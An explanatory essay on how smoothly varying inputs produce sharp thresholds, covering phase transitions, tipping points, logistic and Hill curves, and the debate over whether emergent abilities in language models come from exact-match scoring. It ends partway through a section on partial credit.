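# How smoothly varying inputs can produce sharp output thresholds

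## What makes a threshold sharp

A threshold is a value of an input near which an output changes character. Water at sea-level pressure stays liquid as it warms from 20 °C to 99 °C, then boils at 100 °C. An infection fades if each patient passes it to slightly fewer than one other person on average, but it can spread through a whole population if the average is slightly above one. Physicists, mathematicians, ecologists and epidemiologists have all built theories of such changes, but they don't all mean the same thing by a threshold. Some theories describe a true break in the output, while others describe a steep stretch of a smooth curve. They all address how something can change suddenly when the temperature, data or computing power it depends on rises steadily.

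The cause of a sharp threshold matters for artificial intelligence because developers train successive models with steadily more computation. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as computation grows, and some explanations for this appeal to phase transitions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reply, from Schaeffer and colleagues, that the scoring rule may produce the jump, while smoother measures of the same models improve gradually.

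### The basic terms

The control parameter is the input that an experimenter, or the outside world, varies smoothly. The order parameter is the output whose change marks the transition. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of eleven cases from magnets to energy systems, uses a magnetic metal to illustrate both. Temperature is the control parameter. The order parameter is the net magnetisation, the sum of an enormous number of atomic magnets, which is zero above a certain temperature and non-zero below it. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) lists order parameters for other transitions, including the density of a fluid and the size of a connected cluster in a random network.

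A discontinuity, or jump, is a point where the output changes by a fixed amount no matter how little the input changes. The density of water drops about 1,600-fold at the boiling point, and heating the water more gently does not make the drop smaller. Steepness is a weaker notion. It is the change in output per unit of input, a finite number that depends on the units. If an extra hour of study lifts a pass rate from 40% to 60%, the steepness is 20 percentage points per hour, or a third of a percentage point per minute.

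The transition window is the range of inputs over which the output goes from near its low value to near its high value, for example from 10% to 90%. Perkins (2024), in *Searching for (sharp) thresholds in random structures*, calls it the scaling window and introduces it with a trial of N coin flips. Each coin lands heads with probability p, and the trial succeeds if at least a third of the coins land heads. The chance of success rises smoothly with p and passes one half near p = 1/3. By the normal approximation, the 10%-to-90% window is about 1.21/√N wide, which is 0.12 for a hundred coins, 0.012 for ten thousand and 0.0012 for a million.

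This threshold is sharp because its location stays at one third while the window narrows, becoming negligible relative to that location as the system grows. A coarse threshold, by contrast, has a window that remains a fixed fraction of its location at every size. One example is the appearance of triangles in a random network of n nodes, where each pair is linked with probability p = c/n. As Perkins explains, the number of triangles in a large network of this kind follows a Poisson distribution with mean c³/6, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − exp(−c³/6). This chance reaches 10% at c ≈ 0.86 and 90% at c ≈ 2.40. Adding nodes moves both ends of the window in p toward zero, but the upper end stays about 2.8 times the lower one. Both labels describe a family of systems of growing size, so a single curve from one system cannot show which applies.

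### Four things people call sudden

The most common case is a smooth curve with a steep section. With ten thousand coins, an observer who tries only p = 0.30 and p = 0.36 sees almost certain failure and then almost certain success. Finer sampling shows a continuous rise between them, with each increase of 0.001 in p near one third adding about 8.5 percentage points to the chance of success. A pass mark can make gradual progress look even more abrupt, because a score that records only pass or fail jumps from 0 to 1 while the underlying skill improves slowly.

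A jump in an equilibrium state arises differently. An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays if nothing disturbs it. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a stable equilibrium as the bottom of a valley in a landscape whose shape depends on the control parameter. As the parameter changes, the valley grows shallower, and at a critical value it disappears, so the system has to move to another valley some distance away. The resting state therefore jumps even though the landscape changes smoothly. This requires only one variable, not a large number of parts. Ecologists apply this picture to shallow lakes, which can rest in a clear state dominated by plants or a murky one dominated by algae, and they call the critical value a tipping point. It is less settled whether real lakes behave this way. Krueger and colleagues cite work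 in which algae rise in proportion to nutrients over several years, with no sign of two alternative states.

A phase transition can involve a break that exists only in a system of infinite size. Kadanoff's argument for this uses a model magnet made of "spins", each of which points up or down. All the magnet's equilibrium properties follow from one sum, which has a term e^(−E/T) for every possible arrangement of the spins, where E is the energy of the arrangement and T the temperature. A hundred spins have about 10³⁰ arrangements, which is still a finite number, and a finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth and positive. Its logarithm, from which the magnetisation follows, is therefore smooth too, so no finite magnet of this kind can have a jump or a kink. Below the critical temperature, the magnetisation of a small system passes gradually through zero as the magnetic field reverses.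 This change gets steeper as the number of spins increases, but becomes a jump only in the infinite limit.

With no field applied, the infinite magnet also has a subtler break at its critical temperature. Its magnetisation is exactly zero above that temperature and grows from zero below it, so the graph has a sharp corner rather than a jump. Physicists call this a continuous transition, and reserve "first-order" for transitions in which the order parameter (here, the magnetisation) jumps.

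*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) sets out the resulting puzzle that real systems are finite yet seem to have phase transitions. The point was contentious enough that in 1937, as Kadanoff recounts, the chairman of a meeting in memory of the physicist van der Waals put to a vote whether the sum over arrangements could explain a sharp transition at all. Kadanoff regards a phase transition as an extrapolation from the behaviour of large bodies. The extrapolation introduces no measurable error for a spoonful of water, which has more than 10²³ molecules, but the error may be considerable for a system of a few hundred parts. Zhao (2026) applies the idea to families of neural networks in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning: each finite model can have a smooth performance curve even though the limiting curve is sharp, and a claim of emergence has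 to specify both the family and the measure of performance.

People also call it sudden when a process goes from dying out to sustaining itself. The control parameter here is the reproduction number R, the mean number of further events that one event causes. Starting from 100 infections, about 35 people are newly infected in the tenth generation if R is 0.9, and about 259 if R is 1.1. By the fiftieth generation, the first outbreak is down to less than one expected case and the second is past 11,000, provided enough people remain to infect. Although the outbreak's fate changes at R = 1, the eventual level of disease rises continuously from zero. In the simplest model in which people can catch the infection again, the infected share of the population settles at 1 − 1/R for R above one, which is 1% at R = 1.01 and 9% at R = 1.1.

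Similar terms obscure these differences. Krueger and colleagues point out that in physics a "critical point" marks a continuous transition, whereas in the literature on tipping a "critical transition" is an abrupt jump. A reader of both fields can easily mistake a result about one kind of transition for a result about the other.

### Sudden with respect to what

A claim that something changes suddenly is incomplete until it names the variable on the horizontal axis. The simplest equation with a tipping point makes this concrete. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, uses it in the form

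dx/dt = −x² − μ,

where x is the state, t is time and μ is the control parameter. While μ is negative there is a stable equilibrium at x = √(−μ) and an unstable one at x = −√(−μ). They meet at μ = 0, and for positive μ there is none. Plotted against μ, the resting state ends abruptly. (In a fuller model, another equilibrium would be waiting lower down.) Plotted against time, x moves continuously, and it can move very slowly. Integrating the equation gives a passage time of about π/√μ through the region where the equilibrium used to be: 31 time units at μ = 0.01 and 314 at μ = 0.0001. The more narrowly a system crosses the threshold, the longer it lingers.

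Hastings and colleagues note that, because of this delay, a coral reef that has in effect already tipped could still recover if people acted quickly, and a brief overshoot of the threshold need not cause tipping if the parameter returns soon enough. A system can also stay in an apparently stable regime long after the parameter has changed and then shift, so that the record shows an abrupt event with no change in conditions around that time.

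*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes systems that tip because an input changes too fast for the state to keep up, even though no equilibrium loses its stability along the way. If the input moved slowly through the same range, these systems would not tip. The threshold is in the input's rate of change, so a graph of equilibrium against input would not show it.

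Whether a change is sharp can also depend on the route between two states. When water boils in an open pan, its density changes abruptly. McKenzie (2025) explains in *Emergence* that water can also go from the same liquid state to the same vapour state with no abrupt change. This happens if the pressure is raised beyond the critical point, where the distinction between liquid and gas disappears, and the water is then heated before the pressure is lowered again.

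Ecologists also distinguish between a system's state and its parameters. In the strict usage of *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025), a threshold is the boundary between the states that lead to one equilibrium and the states that lead to another, while a tipping point is the parameter value at which an equilibrium appears, vanishes or changes stability. A large enough shock can push a lake across a threshold without any change in the parameter. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (2026) reports that in social data, whether a tipping point shows up at all can depend on the time window researchers choose.

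### The mechanisms compared

The table sets out the main mechanisms. Its entries describe the standard version of each one, and real cases often depart from them.

| Mechanism | What varies smoothly | What changes sharply | Infinite size needed? | Reverses at the same point? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve | Dose, effort or computing power | The output, within a window; nothing jumps | No | Yes | Yes, the output is already rising |
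| Pass-or-fail scoring | Underlying skill | The reported score | No | Yes | Only in the underlying skill |
| Tipping point with feedback | Outside pressure, such as nutrients entering a lake | The equilibrium the system occupies | No | No | Often, if the pressure changes slowly |
| First-order phase transition | Temperature or magnetic field | Density or magnetisation | Yes, for a true jump | Yes at equilibrium; in practice the change can lag | Usually little |
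| Continuous phase transition | Temperature | The slope of the magnetisation curve | Yes, for a true kink | Yes | Yes, fluctuations grow |
| Sharp threshold in a random structure | Probability of each link or coin | Probability that the whole has some property | Yes, for the window to vanish | Yes | Depends on the property |
| Self-sustaining growth | Reproduction number | Whether activity dies out or persists | Yes, for an exact threshold; chance blurs it in a finite population | Yes, in the simplest models | Yes, chains of events lengthen near one |

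Everyday language misleads most in the column on reversal. Lohmann explains that researchers call tipping irreversible because two stable states coexist over a range of the parameter, so a return requires moving the parameter back by a finite amount, possibly further than the change that caused the tipping. This is called hysteresis, and "irreversible" in this sense means that the system does not return at the same point, not that it never returns. Boiling is as abrupt as anything in the table, but the vapour condenses again once it gives up its heat. Krueger and colleagues conclude from their eleven cases that abruptness, hysteresis, irreversibility and predictability do not typically occur together. Evidence for one of these properties is therefore weak evidence for the others.

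The warning column is the least reliable. Near a tipping point, a system usually recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the equation above, the recovery rate is 2√(−μ), so it falls from 2 at μ = −1 to 0.2 at μ = −0.01. Field results are mixed. Krueger and colleagues report a whole-lake experiment in which slower recovery and growing variability preceded a shift by more than a year, but also a study of five shifts in natural lakes where the indicators agreed poorly with one another. Lohmann adds that the same signals can accompany harmless changes, and that even a genuine warning can't be used to tell which state comes next. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) argues that nobody can measure the skill of a tipping forecast that gives no timescale.

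The amount of warning before a collapse sometimes depends on how much the parts of a system vary. Krueger and colleagues describe a bundle of fibres under a slowly increasing load, in which the load on each broken fibre shifts to the remaining ones. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few failures can bring down the whole bundle with no earlier cascade. If their strengths vary moderately, bursts of breakage grow larger as collapse approaches. If their strengths vary widely, damage accumulates gradually and there may be no single catastrophic threshold.

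## S-shaped curves and the choice of horizontal axis

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size rises exponentially until something limits it. The simplest limit is a fixed ceiling. Let y be the share of the ceiling already reached, and suppose growth slows in proportion to the room left:

dy/dx = k·y·(1 − y).

While y is small the last factor is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches 1, growth dies away. Dividing both sides by y(1 − y) turns the left side into the rate of change of ln(y/(1 − y)), the logarithm of the odds. The log-odds therefore rise at a constant rate k, and solving for y gives the logistic curve,

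y = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where x₀ is the input at which y reaches one half. "Sigmoid" is a looser name for any S-shaped curve, although papers on machine learning usually mean this one.

The transition window is the range of input over which y rises from 10% to 90%. Across it, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, so the log-odds increase by 2 ln 9 = ln 81, or about 4.39. Since the log-odds increase by k per unit of input, the window is ln 81/k units wide. Doubling k halves this width, but it stays above zero for any finite k.

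In many applications equal ratios of the input matter, rather than equal amounts. Putting ln x in place of x, ln K in place of x₀ and h in place of k turns the exponential into a power:

y = x^h/(K^h + x^h).

Biochemists call this the Hill function and use it to describe the response to a dose, where K is the dose that gives half the maximum effect. Its window is (ln 81)/h wide in ln x, so the input must grow by a factor of 81^(1/h) to cross it. This factor is 81 for h = 1, 9 for h = 2 and 3 for h = 4.

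### One curve on three axes

Suppose a model's accuracy on some test follows a Hill function of training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, with h = 1 and K = 10²⁴. Suppose also, for illustration, that compute grows fourfold a year.

| Accuracy | Compute (operations) | log₁₀ of compute | Years since 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10²³ | 23.05 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.3 × 10²³ | 23.52 | 0.8 |
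| 50% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.00 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.48 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 24.95 | 3.2 |

Plotted against log compute, accuracy follows a symmetrical S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50%. Plotted against compute itself, it shows diminishing returns throughout, because the slope, K/(K + C)², falls from the first operation. The first 10²⁴ operations add 50 percentage points, the next 10²⁴ add 17, and the third 10²⁴ add 8. The curve is also S-shaped against time, because log compute rises linearly when compute grows by a constant factor each year. If compute quadruples each year, accuracy takes ln 81/ln 4, or about 3.2, years to rise from 10% to 90%. If compute only doubles each year, the same rise takes 6.3 years.

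The second and third graphs plot the same numbers, but a reader shown only the third might well call the change rapid, while a reader shown only the second would probably say the technology's progress was slowing.

### What survives a change of labels

Relabelling an axis means replacing each value with a new one through a continuous, strictly increasing function, such as the logarithm. A jump survives any such change. Suppose the output f(x) approaches a as x rises towards c, and a larger value b as x falls towards c. Relabel the horizontal axis by u = φ(x) and the vertical axis by v = ψ(y). Since φ and its inverse are both continuous and increasing, u approaches φ(c) from a given side exactly when x approaches c from the same side. The new output therefore approaches ψ(a) as u rises towards φ(c), and ψ(b) as u falls towards it. Because ψ is strictly increasing, ψ(a) is still less than ψ(b),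 so the jump remains, though its size may change. The same argument works for a downward jump. Relabelling also cannot create a jump, since a continuous function of a continuous function is continuous. This result does not apply to a pass mark, as in exact-match scoring, because a pass mark is not a continuous relabelling.

Relabelling the axes can, however, change the slope. By the chain rule, the new slope is ψ′(y)·f′(x)/φ′(x), and a suitable choice of labels can make that any positive number. Relabelling can also remove curvature, since any continuous, strictly increasing curve becomes a straight line when its inverse is used to relabel the vertical axis. For a Hill function, this amounts to plotting log-odds against log compute, which gives a line of slope h.

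Changing the horizontal axis can also move or remove an inflection point, where a curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. With h = 2, the inflection point is at 50% accuracy on a log axis and at 25% on a linear one. With h = 1, the curve has no inflection point on a linear axis. The middle of an S is therefore a poor guide to where "something happened", unless there is a separate reason to prefer that axis.

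One weaker feature stays the same under any relabelling of the horizontal axis. If a curve is exactly flat up to some input and rises after it, the flat stretch still ends at that input.

### Replacing compute with loss or date

Each compute total has exactly one logarithm. It does not have exactly one pretraining loss, the average penalty a language model incurs for assigning low probability to the next piece of text (a "token"). Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

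L = E + a/p^α + b/d^β,

where p is the number of the model's parameters, d is the number of training tokens and the other symbols are fitted constants. Compute is proportional to p times d. One budget can pay for a large model and little data or a small model and a lot of data, and the losses will differ. Only under a fixed rule for splitting the budget does loss become a decreasing function of compute, so that swapping one for the other merely relabels the axis and reverses its direction.

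Replacing compute with loss on the horizontal axis can remove an apparent threshold. Two models trained with equal compute may score very differently because one divided its compute better between model size and training data. Their scores form a vertical gap when plotted against compute, but may lie on a gentle slope when plotted against loss. The change of axis can also create a threshold. If a skill matters for only one token in ten thousand, reducing the loss on those tokens by 5, a huge improvement, lowers the average loss by only 0.0005. If little else improves meanwhile, the skill will rise steeply when plotted against loss, however gradually it grew with compute.

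Release date is an even more misleading horizontal axis. The best publicly available score stays constant between releases, so it actually jumps when plotted against date. With the curve in the table, if a developer releases one model at 2.5 × 10²³ operations and the next, two years later, at 4 × 10²⁴, the record rises from 20% to 80% on the day of the second release.

A date axis also reflects improvements in data and training methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the 98th-percentile score of models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in its data. Between those dates, the score rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. A plot of the mathematics scores against parameter count would show a vertical streak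 at 13 billion, caused entirely by variables not on the axis.

### The loss threshold of 2024 and what followed

Du, Zeng and colleagues argued in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that loss is the better axis. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss scored about equally on 12 test sets, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two collections of exam questions and two language versions of a set of mathematical word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The pattern on the exam questions persisted when the team measured the probability given to the correct answer instead of right-or-wrong accuracy. They proposed calling an ability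 emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

A curve that is flat and then climbs gradually has at most a sudden change in slope, not a jump. Changing the variable on the horizontal axis doesn't remove the point where the flat stretch ends, so a threshold loss η corresponds to a threshold model size when the amount of data is fixed. Du and colleagues derive the formula. It is harder to establish that the stretch is really flat. On a test of a thousand four-option questions, chance alone moves a guesser's score by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, which is enough to hide slow early improvement.

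*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a small-scale follow-up in which larger models acquired a recall skill after fewer training examples, but nearly all sizes acquired it at about the same loss, 0.065. The smallest model acquired it at a loss about 0.02 higher.

The number 2.2, however, is specific to one body of training text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared over 6,000 saved models, changing one ingredient at a time. Changing the training data shifted the curve that links general loss to loss on test questions. Changing the model size barely moved it, and even switching from the usual transformer architecture to a very different one, Mamba, had little effect. In one case, a Mamba model's score on a science exam stayed flat, never beating chance, while its loss on the correct answers kept falling along a smooth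 curve.

The text used to measure loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models appeared to gain the skill sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. By 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues were treating loss as a guide to capability only where the pretraining data stay the same. Loss is a useful axis under that condition, but a shared loss threshold has no clear meaning across developers who train on different text.

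### How well sigmoids predict

Much recent forecasting goes back to compute and fits an S-curve to its logarithm. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Their curve is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

a Hill function with a floor R₀ and a ceiling A. In one comparison they estimated B at 2.01 for their own recipe and 1.77 for a variant, so 10% to 90% of the gain takes roughly a ninefold increase in compute for the first and a twelvefold increase for the second.

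For their longest run, they fitted a sigmoid to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and extended it to 100,000. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if the fit began at 5,000 hours. The sigmoid did well here, but this tests only its upper bend. The fit leaves out the early phase, when reward rose fast and almost in a straight line, and the extrapolation is only twofold. The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In an earlier version of the method, greater numerical precision in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

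*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives theoretical conditions, including training on a single prompt, under which benchmark reward is approximately a sigmoid in log compute. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how close the log-odds of choosing certain solution strategies are to linear in log compute, the property that defined the logistic above. The fitted floor and ceiling may differ from the model's starting score and eventual limit, which is a reason to interpret them cautiously.

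Over a short range, an S-shaped curve can look straight. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models reinforcement-learning reward as a straight line in log compute and presents this as a local approximation. Between 30% and 70% of its height, a logistic curve stays within about 1.2 percentage points of its tangent at the midpoint, so the two are hard to tell apart with modest data.

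Pretraining compute predicts scores less closely, because developers refine the same base model in so many ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted sigmoids to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, using thousands of models and six benchmarks. They fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. The share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. Compute clearly helps, but an error of 2.2 points is not small when only 2% of models should lie above the curve. The tests also covered only the range of compute already observed. Four of the six curves were stable over time, while the one for mathematics kept rising.

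Longer extrapolation can fail badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), a sigmoid in log training steps closely matched a model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, up to 80,000 steps. At 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute, the sigmoid overestimated accuracy by 0.11.

### No single family of curves

The logistic also has rivals with the same general look. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, model accuracy Q, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, by

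−ln Q = A/C^α.

This curve is also S-shaped in log compute, but it is asymmetric and steepest at an accuracy of 1/e, or 37%. With α = 1, raising accuracy from 10% to 50% takes 3.3 times as much compute, and raising it from 50% to 90% multiplies compute by another 6.6. For a Hill function with h = 1, each of these steps takes nine times as much compute. Krajewski and colleagues tested their formula on models with up to 6.7 times the compute of those used in the fit. Its average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a "broken" power law, a more flexible curve with one change of regime. Each formula had the lower error on six benchmarks. Predicting accuracy directly from compute also worked better than predicting loss first and then accuracy, because the errors of the two steps compound.

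Many tasks fit none of these shapes. Of the 46 that Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined, only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Others got worse, reversed direction, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify, and a few had the late, steep rise of a "breakthrough".

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to extend accuracy curves instead of fitting a formula. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves in loss. The logistic curves were given the true future loss, but the network had the advantage of seeing the first fifth of each new run's accuracy record, which the logistic curves did not. A version of the network with no loss information also beat the logistic curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The errors of both logistic and broken-law fits were about four times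 as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar models, which is stronger evidence against a universal curve. A sigmoid is a reasonable first guess for a bounded score, but its success on one task is little evidence that it will fit another.

### Whether capability has a unit

Compute has a natural unit, the operation, but capability has no obvious equivalent. A higher score normally indicates a better model, but equal gains in score need not be equal gains in ability. Going from 50% to 60% and going from 89% to 99% are both gains of ten points, but in log-odds the second is about six times as large. Indices that pool many benchmarks do not solve this problem, because they assume a particular curve, usually the logistic, between ability and score, and that assumption fixes the spacing of the scale. If any smooth rise can be drawn as a straight line by rescaling the axis,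 then the claim that "capability accelerated" depends partly on the scale chosen.

Decisions don't require a unit for capability in general, because they depend on consequences, and many consequences have their own units, such as money, hours of work, or the number of successful attacks. If a system makes a thousand attempts to break into computers, increasing its success rate from 0.1% to 5% raises the expected number of break-ins from one to fifty, and rescaling the axis doesn't change those numbers. The steepness of such a quantity, per year or per dollar of compute, is therefore meaningful.

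This reply works for quantities that people can count directly. It is weaker for a benchmark score used as a proxy for consequences, because consequences may change sharply over some ranges of the score, and for most benchmarks nobody has measured how the two are related.

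## Scoring rules that make gradual improvement look sudden

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper identified such abilities from graphs of test score against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The score stays near the level of guessing over several orders of magnitude, then climbs well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models began to climb only at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

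Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They used the term "phase transition" loosely, for any dramatic change in behaviour. They also cautioned that many of their tests gave no credit for a partly correct answer, which could make a series of small improvements look like a sudden one. On six of the emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling at model sizes where the score was still flat.

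### One wrong token and the answer fails

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned this doubt into a calculation. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match rule awards a point only if all L tokens are right, so the expected score is p^L. For an answer of 30 tokens:

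| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line as p rises, while the exact-match score hardly moves at first and then rises steeply. The score never jumps, since p^L is a smooth function of p. It rises slightly even where it looks flat, but a short test can't detect this. At p = 0.80, a model would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about 88% of the time.

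To draw the curve against model size, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token fall as a power of the number of parameters N. Then p = exp(−(c/N)^α), where c and α are positive constants, and

exact-match score = exp(−L·(c/N)^α).

This is the asymmetric S-curve that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted directly to benchmark results. A longer answer moves the curve to the right on a logarithmic axis but doesn't make it steeper. For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the exponent has to shrink from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22, so N must grow by a factor of 22^(1/α) whatever the value of L. The threshold in model size is therefore coarse, in the sense used earlier. Scores for longer answers seem to rise more suddenly on a published graph because scores for short answers have already risen at the smallest model size shown.

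Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, reached the same formula from measurements. They measured the share of cases in which the correct token ranked among a model's top k guesses. They used rank instead of probability because many systems output the top-ranked token, and a token with probability 0.28 may rank first or third. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of this share fell as a power of model size, as long as k was small compared with the vocabulary. Raising the share to the power of the answer length gives an S-curve. In this formula, longer answers only shift the transition, although Yue and colleagues describe them as sharpening it.

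Their small exponents also pose a difficulty. For the top-ranked token, α was below 0.1. Even at 0.1, doubling a model's size would raise an exact-match score of 1% to only about 1.4%, and going from 10% to 90% would take a more than ten-trillionfold increase in size. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a 2023 reply, Wei points to a spike in GPT-3's arithmetic score between 7 and 13 billion parameters. All-or-nothing scoring can't turn the slow improvement of an average token into such a spike, so the tokens in arithmetic answers must have improved much faster with size than those in ordinary text. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't depend on any particular power law, but it does need p to rise fast enough on the task being tested.

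### Three tests of the argument

The first test used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy seemed to emerge suddenly when the answers had four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved gradually. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts. These results are good evidence that the zeros in earlier graphs came partly from tests with too few questions. They are weaker evidence that performance improves smoothly with model size, because the four models differ widely in size, with the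 largest 26 times as big as the next.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many claimed emergent abilities. They gave each curve an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had annotated by hand, two metrics accounted for over 92% of cases: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability. This percentage is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics, since a rarely used metric has few chances to show a jump. A comparison within one model family, LaMDA, gives more direct evidence. Its sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when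 Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

In the third test, the researchers tried to produce emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to produce an apparent sudden jump, but they can't show that scoring rules produced the jumps reported for language models.

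Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, but they do not claim that language models cannot have such abilities. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's narrower claim, since a steep exact-match curve neither establishes nor rules out an abrupt change inside the model.

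Partial-credit scoring doesn't always remove the jumps. Wei and colleagues had already tried several partial-credit metrics on three BIG-Bench tasks, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues responded with simulations in which two of these metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, also rose steeply. BLEU, for example, looks for matching runs of up to four words and can give zero to a perfect three-word answer. This objection is harder to apply to loss, which has no threshold for a correct answer. On one of the tasks, transliterating phonetic symbols, the loss also had a large kink where the score began to rise sharply. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

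### What an average token conceals

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that token errors are not independent, but part of their calculation doesn't require independence. If a model generates an answer by sampling, its chance of producing that answer exactly is, by the chain rule of probability, the product of each token's chance given that all the earlier ones are right. The questionable step is replacing these chances, which vary across positions and questions, with a single average p.

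The error can be large. Suppose a model is certain to get every token right on the easy half of a test, and has a 90% chance of getting each token right on the hard half. Its average token accuracy is 95%, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 21%. The true score is 52%, because the model gets all the easy questions and 4% of the hard ones. Two models with the same average token accuracy can therefore have very different exact-match scores. Zhao recommends separating questions by difficulty before claiming emergence, because a mixture of easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold that neither group shows alone.

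The assumption of smooth progress on each token is also doubtful. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped over a short stretch of training, then settled at a lower level. The average loss followed a smooth power law because these drops happened at different times, many early in training and progressively fewer later. The researchers found the same pattern when they varied the amount of data or the size of the model.

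A smooth average loss is therefore weak evidence that progress on a narrow task will be smooth, because averaging can hide sudden changes. If the tokens that matter for arithmetic depend on the same piece of learning, they might all improve together, which would produce the fast rise in p that the GPT-3 spike requires. This is a conjecture about arithmetic, since Wang and colleagues measured a broad mixture of text and code.

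### Partial credit and the outcome that matters

Wei defends strict scoring mainly by arguing that it often measures exactly what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is close. Any scheme for giving 37 partial credit would also be somewhat arbitrary.

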